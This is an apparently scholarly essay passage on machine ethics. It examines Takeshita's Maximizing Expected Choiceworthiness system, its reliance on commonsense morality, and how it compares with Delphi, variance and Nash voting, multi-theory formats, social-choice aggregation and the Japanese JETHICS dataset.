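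Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki propose a template for each model to supply the missing reasons. The utilitarian template, for example, would state that action A is more choiceworthy than action B because it has higher utility. This would add very little, since a user who sees the utilitarian score already knows which action has the higher utility. The students wanted to know why it is higher, and the researchers agree that the system should ideally explain this too. They point to AiSocrates, a method in which a large language model answers an ethical question on the basis of particular moral principles. Such an answer would explain the utilitarian score only if it reflected how the utilitarian model reached that score.

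One student suggested that MEC could also be useful by prompting users to reconsider their own judgments. *A Defense of Moral AI Enhancement* (Takeshita, 2023, in Japanese) had already defended this role. It covers three kinds of AI system for helping people become more moral: advisers, which use information about the user and the surroundings; debaters, which argue with the user; and systems that only answer questions, such as Delphi. Takeshita admits that this last kind improves a user's understanding less than the others do, and that Delphi provides neither reasons nor facts. When asked whether Donald Trump was the 46th president of the United States, Delphi replied "It's expected".

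Takeshita argues that even a bare answer can start someone thinking. Suppose a person who sees no need to become vegan asks an AI whether they should, and it answers yes. Curious, the person reads about factory farming and comes to believe that there are good reasons to give up animal products. That belief rests on the reading, which the AI's answer only prompted. Users can also treat an answer as one piece of evidence among others.

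The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to relying on machines for moral advice. In his example, Adam must decide whether doctors should continue treating his comatose father, who could live another ten years in poor health or die now and save three people through organ donation. Adam consults an app that perfectly reproduces the advice of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well that night. Sparrow calls this foolish because the dilemma is Adam's own and he cannot pass the responsibility to an app. Takeshita grants for the sake of argument that Adam should not simply defer to the app, but replies that Adam could still use its advice while thinking the decision through himself.

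This is a more modest role than making decisions, and in one respect it suits MEC better than Delphi. When MEC's three theory-based models disagree, their separate verdicts could show the user that the question needs more thought. The students gave their opinions of the systems, but nobody measured whether using MEC changed or improved anyone's judgment. Takeshita also reports that about ten people who tried Delphi all began by trying to trick it into making mistakes, so users may not take the answers seriously enough to reconsider their own views.

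### Common sense as the yardstick

Takeshita's team built a theory-based system partly because common sense can be mistaken, yet they judged it by how well it agreed with common sense. They acknowledge this tension and argue that perfect agreement would be undesirable, since the advantage of a theory is that its judgments do not simply follow common opinion. But they consider some agreement necessary, because people would not want to use a system whose judgments were too far from their own. They describe the right amount of agreement as controversial.

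The reply justifies requiring a minimum level of agreement, and all three models are well above chance, but it does not justify treating 82.3 per cent as better than 77.1 per cent. Once agreement is high enough for people to accept the system, a further rise could mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that it corrects fewer of ours. To find out which, someone would have to check the items on which MEC disagreed with the crowdworkers and decide who was right. On the short ETHICS items, most of the disagreements are probably MEC's mistakes, because the dataset includes only cases on which people largely agree.

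For the same reason, neither experiment shows what MEC does when moral uncertainty matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their system on moral dilemmas. Hendrycks's team had already collected about 1,000 contested scenarios, on which users of an online forum were split, to test whether models could detect disagreement. These scenarios have no agreed answers to score against, but testing the system on them would have shown how often the three theory-based models disagree, and which of them MEC's output matches when they do.

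## How the design compares with other approaches to machine ethics

MEC and Delphi matched the philosophy students' judgments about equally often. The designs differ more in where their moral judgments come from and what happens when those judgments conflict.

### Learning from people's judgments

Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to show many people many moral cases and look for patterns in their verdicts. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns, in a back-and-forth process that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi only finds the patterns and does not correct them with such principles.

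The main evidence offered for Delphi is how well it predicts crowdworkers' answers. It matched 92.8 per cent of them, while GPT-4, a later model, matched 79.5 per cent without examples of the task. This shows that training on a crowd's answers helps a model predict that crowd, but not that the model judges well.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers out of Delphi soon after it went online in October 2021, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues later measured the bias themselves by combining 213 social groups with 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counting every disagreement as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but on about 6 per cent of those about socioeconomic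 groups. The overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent when the wording was changed to "should have the right", because "have the right" can also describe the world as it is.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task of training models to make ethical judgments from text, however accurate the model. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but there is no such check on an average of moral opinions, which often just reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce those views.

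Delphi's makers present it as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that answers "it's wrong" is giving a verdict on what people ought to do. I think they are right about at least some uses. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose sentences for a story-writing program so that the stories would be more prosocial, which made the crowd's opinions a standard for the stories.

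Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views improve through debate, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can debate with an average or hold it responsible. They object to deriving norms from ETHICS for the same reason, so the objection also applies to MEC's three models. MEC does give users more to dispute, since they can see each model's output and weight. But the utilitarian score is based only on crowdworkers' rankings, which are all a user who disputes it can examine.

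One alternative to Moral AI is to make machines safe without moral reasoning, as a seat belt is. In Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki's example of a care robot whose patient refuses medicine, the robot might follow a fixed rule to call a nurse. Their case for Moral AI depends on there being times when no nurse can decide.

### Takeshita's case against commonsense morality

Takeshita came to share part of this criticism. In Chapter 5 of the thesis, Takeshita argues against relying on commonsense morality. *Ethical Considerations on the Limits of Using Commonsense Morality in AI Ethics* (Takeshita, 2025), presented at a Japanese AI conference that May, makes the same case.

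The first problem is that commonsense morality is indeterminate. Most people in Japan think eating pigs is acceptable, but Takeshita, who is also Japanese, does not. A developer could pick a smaller group whose members all agree, but the choice would be arbitrary and the group's morality would hardly count as common.

The other problem is that commonsense morality can be wrong. Past common sense accepted racism and sexism, so today's version probably contains mistakes too. Calling these mistakes assumes that some moral judgments are true, at least relative to a person or culture. Takeshita argues that AI ethics needs this assumption anyway, because research on biased AI would have no point if bias were not wrong.

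Nor does wide agreement guarantee truth. Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual reason for trusting a majority. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

If they all copied their answer from one person, the majority's chance of being right would be only 60 per cent. Takeshita points out that people learn commonsense morality from each other, so their judgments are not independent. This removes one reason for trusting the majority, but it doesn't show that the majority is wrong. The theorem also requires each person to be right more often than not. If 101 people judged independently and each had a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

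Takeshita's main example of a shared mistake is speciesism, which means treating those outside a particular species worse without justification. Factory farms keep pigs, cows and chickens in cramped conditions and kill them for food, although scientists widely agree that these animals can suffer. Takeshita argues that if being human were enough to justify favouring humans, being male could equally justify favouring men. If intelligence were the test instead, infants would fail it and some great apes might pass. Takeshita concludes that the capacity for good and bad experiences is what matters, and that similar interests deserve equal weight. The criticism of common sense requires only the weaker claim that animals' suffering matters more than most people assume.

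Takeshita also tested Delphi, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on speciesist examples from existing datasets, and all three models treated the examples as unproblematic. Prompts against speciesism partly helped GPT-4 but did not help the other two models.

This mistake is a good test of the motive for MEC because a utilitarian theory that counts animals' well-being could correct it. The utilitarian model Takeshita's team trained probably could not, because it rates how pleasant a situation is for one person. It would give a high score to a sentence about enjoying a pork dinner, regardless of the harm to the pig.

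In the thesis's closing chapter, Takeshita addresses the apparent inconsistency of building systems on commonsense morality and then criticising it. Takeshita replies that parts of commonsense morality, such as the rule against wantonly killing innocent people, are both widely shared and very probably right. Users may also benefit from an AI that shares their morality, although an AI that suited a racist user would harm others. Takeshita therefore recommends relying on common sense where necessary and continuing to criticise it.

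That is sensible, but it does not tell a developer which parts to keep. It is also close to the reflective equilibrium that Delphi's makers endorse, so the two sides now disagree more about where corrections should come from than about the goal. Jiang and colleagues corrected Delphi by asking crowdworkers to fix its answers to selected questions from the public website. This cut its error rate on the rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, but it would not help with a mistake the crowdworkers share.

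### Other systems that use several theories

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, described utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and divine command theory (on which an act is right if God wills it) in a machine-readable format. Each description takes up a few kilobytes and requires no training. A suitable machine could switch between the theories to match the views of the person or business it serves. It doesn't weigh them against each other, so when they conflict, it follows the selected theory.

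In Rautenbach and Keet's version of the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless the control system diverts it towards one worker. Utilitarianism favours diverting the train. Egoism does too, because the system acts for the railway company, and one death is better for the company than five. Kantianism and divine command theory oppose it. The format also has a field for whose interests count, and for utilitarianism Rautenbach and Keet entered "humans". Takeshita would object to that entry, but a critic can find and change it much more easily than an assumption hidden in a trained model.

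*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) is much closer to MEC. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward function and credence, and trained agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems. Takeshita and colleagues believed they were the first to build and test a system of this kind, but given this earlier work, that can be true at most for language models that judge written descriptions.

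Nash voting is one of two ways Ecoffet and Lehman tried to settle conflicts between theories. Each theory gets an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and the program scales the votes by the credence given to that theory. The theories compete, so one that only slightly prefers an action may still spend its whole budget on it. As a result, a good compromise that is no theory's first choice cannot win, and raising the stakes for one theory does not increase its influence.

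Their other method, variance voting, resembles Takeshita's version of MEC. Let $V_i(a)$ be the total choiceworthiness that theory $T_i$ expects from action $a$ in the present situation, and let $\bar V_i$ be its average over the available actions. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C(T_i)}{S_i}\,\big(V_i(a)-\bar V_i\big)$$

As before, $C(T_i)$ is the theory's credence. To find $S_i$, the program calculates the variance of the theory's scores across the actions in each situation, averages these variances over the situations the agent meets, adds a tiny number, and takes the square root. The added number prevents division by zero when a theory gives every action the same score.

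The important difference is that $S_i$ stays the same from one situation to the next, whereas Takeshita's team measured the spread separately for each decision. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of choice equally often, each with two options. According to theory X, the options differ by 10 points in one kind and by 2 in the other, while according to theory Y, they always differ by 2. The agent gives the theories equal credence, and they always rank the options in opposite order.

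| | Gap for X, Takeshita's scaling | Gap for X, variance voting | Gap for Y, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes for X | 2 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Low stakes for X | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |

Under Takeshita's scaling, the theories tie every time. Under variance voting, X determines the choices with the highest stakes under X, and Y determines the others. This restores the sensitivity to stakes that was the reason for using MEC, but it also makes a theory's influence depend on which situations the agent meets. Ecoffet and Lehman also found variance voting more vulnerable than Nash voting to irrelevant alternatives, where adding an option changes which of the others wins.

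These researchers tested the combination rule on real conflicts between theories, but supplied the moral content themselves. Their evidence complements that of Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, who trained models to supply the content but tested them on cases with little conflict.

In *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) steer a single large language model to reason with any of several established moral theories, so they need no separate model for each one. They report that this worked on datasets derived from moral theories, and they also compared the theories with existing moral datasets. A developer who wanted one verdict from several theories would still need a rule such as MEC.

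In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the language model DeepSeek V3 gives each moral case three scores, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which add up to 1. A separate set of classifiers, trained together on all the theories, combines these scores with the text and details such as the severity of the consequences. The classifiers then select the best fit from 15 more specific theories.

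This classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent without the DeepSeek scores and 77.8 per cent with the text alone. The benchmark has only 450 cases, and the reported percentages fit a test set of 90, which would mean that adding the scores produced three more correct answers. DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases, so part of the accuracy may come from recognising its style.

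The three scores measure what a case is about and are not credences in the theories. A deontology score of 0.8 means that a case is mostly about duties and rights, not that deontology is 80 per cent likely to be true. If a developer used the scores as credences in MEC, deontology would determine the verdict in most cases about broken promises simply because those cases involve promises. Aijaz and colleagues say that their system does not resolve conflicts between theories.

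Jiang and colleagues' hybrid version of Delphi resolves conflicts between separate judgments rather than between whole theories. It breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's judgment of each part, and adds judgments based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the most consistent overall answer. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's answer was neutral, but the hybrid's was negative. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on deliberately difficult questions and 2 points worse on ordinary ones. The hybrid treats a conflict as a sign that some judgment is mistaken, whereas MEC allows for a conflict between theories that are each consistent.

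### Combining people instead of theories

Developers can also try to avoid moral theory by combining the views of the people a system affects. This is a problem in social choice, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this approach only moves the moral commitments into decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use.

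They illustrate the last choice with a content moderator deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Protecting children is a reason to remove it, while its historical importance and public domain status are reasons to keep it. If the moderator counts the reasons for each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If the moderator instead rules out any option that faces a serious objection, the same considerations make both options unacceptable.

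Some decisions may belong to the individual rather than the group. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that someone who objects to nudity should be able to have their own phone block it, whatever other users think.

I think their argument applies to choosing theories and credences in MEC. In Rautenbach and Keet's trolley case, four theories with equal credences tie at two against two. MEC would leave the train on its course if egoism were removed, but divert it if divine command theory were removed instead. A designer who excludes egoism as too implausible has therefore made a moral judgment that decides the case.

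Credences raise the same problem. Takeshita and colleagues justified equal weights partly with a survey of philosophers, which is a way of combining people's views. A survey of the public or of hospital patients might give different weights, and MEC doesn't specify whom to ask. Takeshita's point about Condorcet's theorem also applies to philosophers, since they learn from each other.

MEC makes some of these commitments easy to see. Baum and Slavkovik want systems whose assumptions are explicit and open to challenge, and a user of MEC could change a credence and see whether the ranking changes. But the user cannot adjust the crowdworkers' judgments inside the three models in the same way.

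### The Japanese dataset and the planned repetition

Takeshita and Rzepka have since built *JETHICS*, a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS with 77,896 examples. They tested GPT-4o on 1,000 examples from each part, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Agreement in the table below is a kappa score, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Part of JETHICS | Examples | Agreement between workers | GPT-4o score (%) |
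|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 19,963 | 0.74 | 94.3 |
| Utilitarianism | 19,529 | 0.18 | 93.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 19,920 | 0.59 | 44.5 |
| Deontology: roles | 4,940 | 0.78 | 87.6 |
| Deontology: requests | 3,008 | 0.61 | 53.2 |
| Justice: impartiality | 5,260 | 0.78 | 53.2 |
| Justice: desert | 5,276 | 0.61 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o averaged 71.3 per cent, and the best Japanese model 49.7 per cent. Outside the commonsense and utilitarian parts, scores are low partly because the test keeps the all-or-nothing marking of ETHICS, in which a model must get every answer in a group right to score. If errors were independent, a model that scored 44.5 per cent on groups of five would get about 85 per cent of single answers right. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were cultural. For example, it found nothing wrong with one person singing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a cartoon for small children, at the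 end of a tearful graduation ceremony.

Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low agreement on utilitarianism to the workers' different ideas of well-being. They consider the finished data sound because they removed the examples with significant disagreement. GPT-4o's score supports this, since the model could hardly match 93.4 per cent of the labels if they were mostly noise. But removing those examples also removes the cases where people disagree about what makes a life go well, which a utilitarian also has to judge.

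Takeshita planned to build Japanese datasets first and combine the theories afterwards, but the MEC experiment took place a year early because English data already existed. A progress report for fiscal 2023 on KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, describes Takeshita's plan to repeat the experiment in fiscal 2024 with models trained on Japanese data, and to compare the results with the English ones as a study of Japanese and American moral psychology. Another planned experiment would test whether MEC still works with newer language models.

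Neither the 2025 thesis nor the JETHICS paper includes these results. The thesis reports only the English experiment, and the paper tests models one at a time. A difference between the Japanese and English systems could also come from how the workers wrote the examples or from the underlying language models, rather than from a difference between the two countries. The newer GPT-4o already scores 94.3 per cent on the Japanese commonsense questions without MEC, which leaves little room for improvement on that kind of test.
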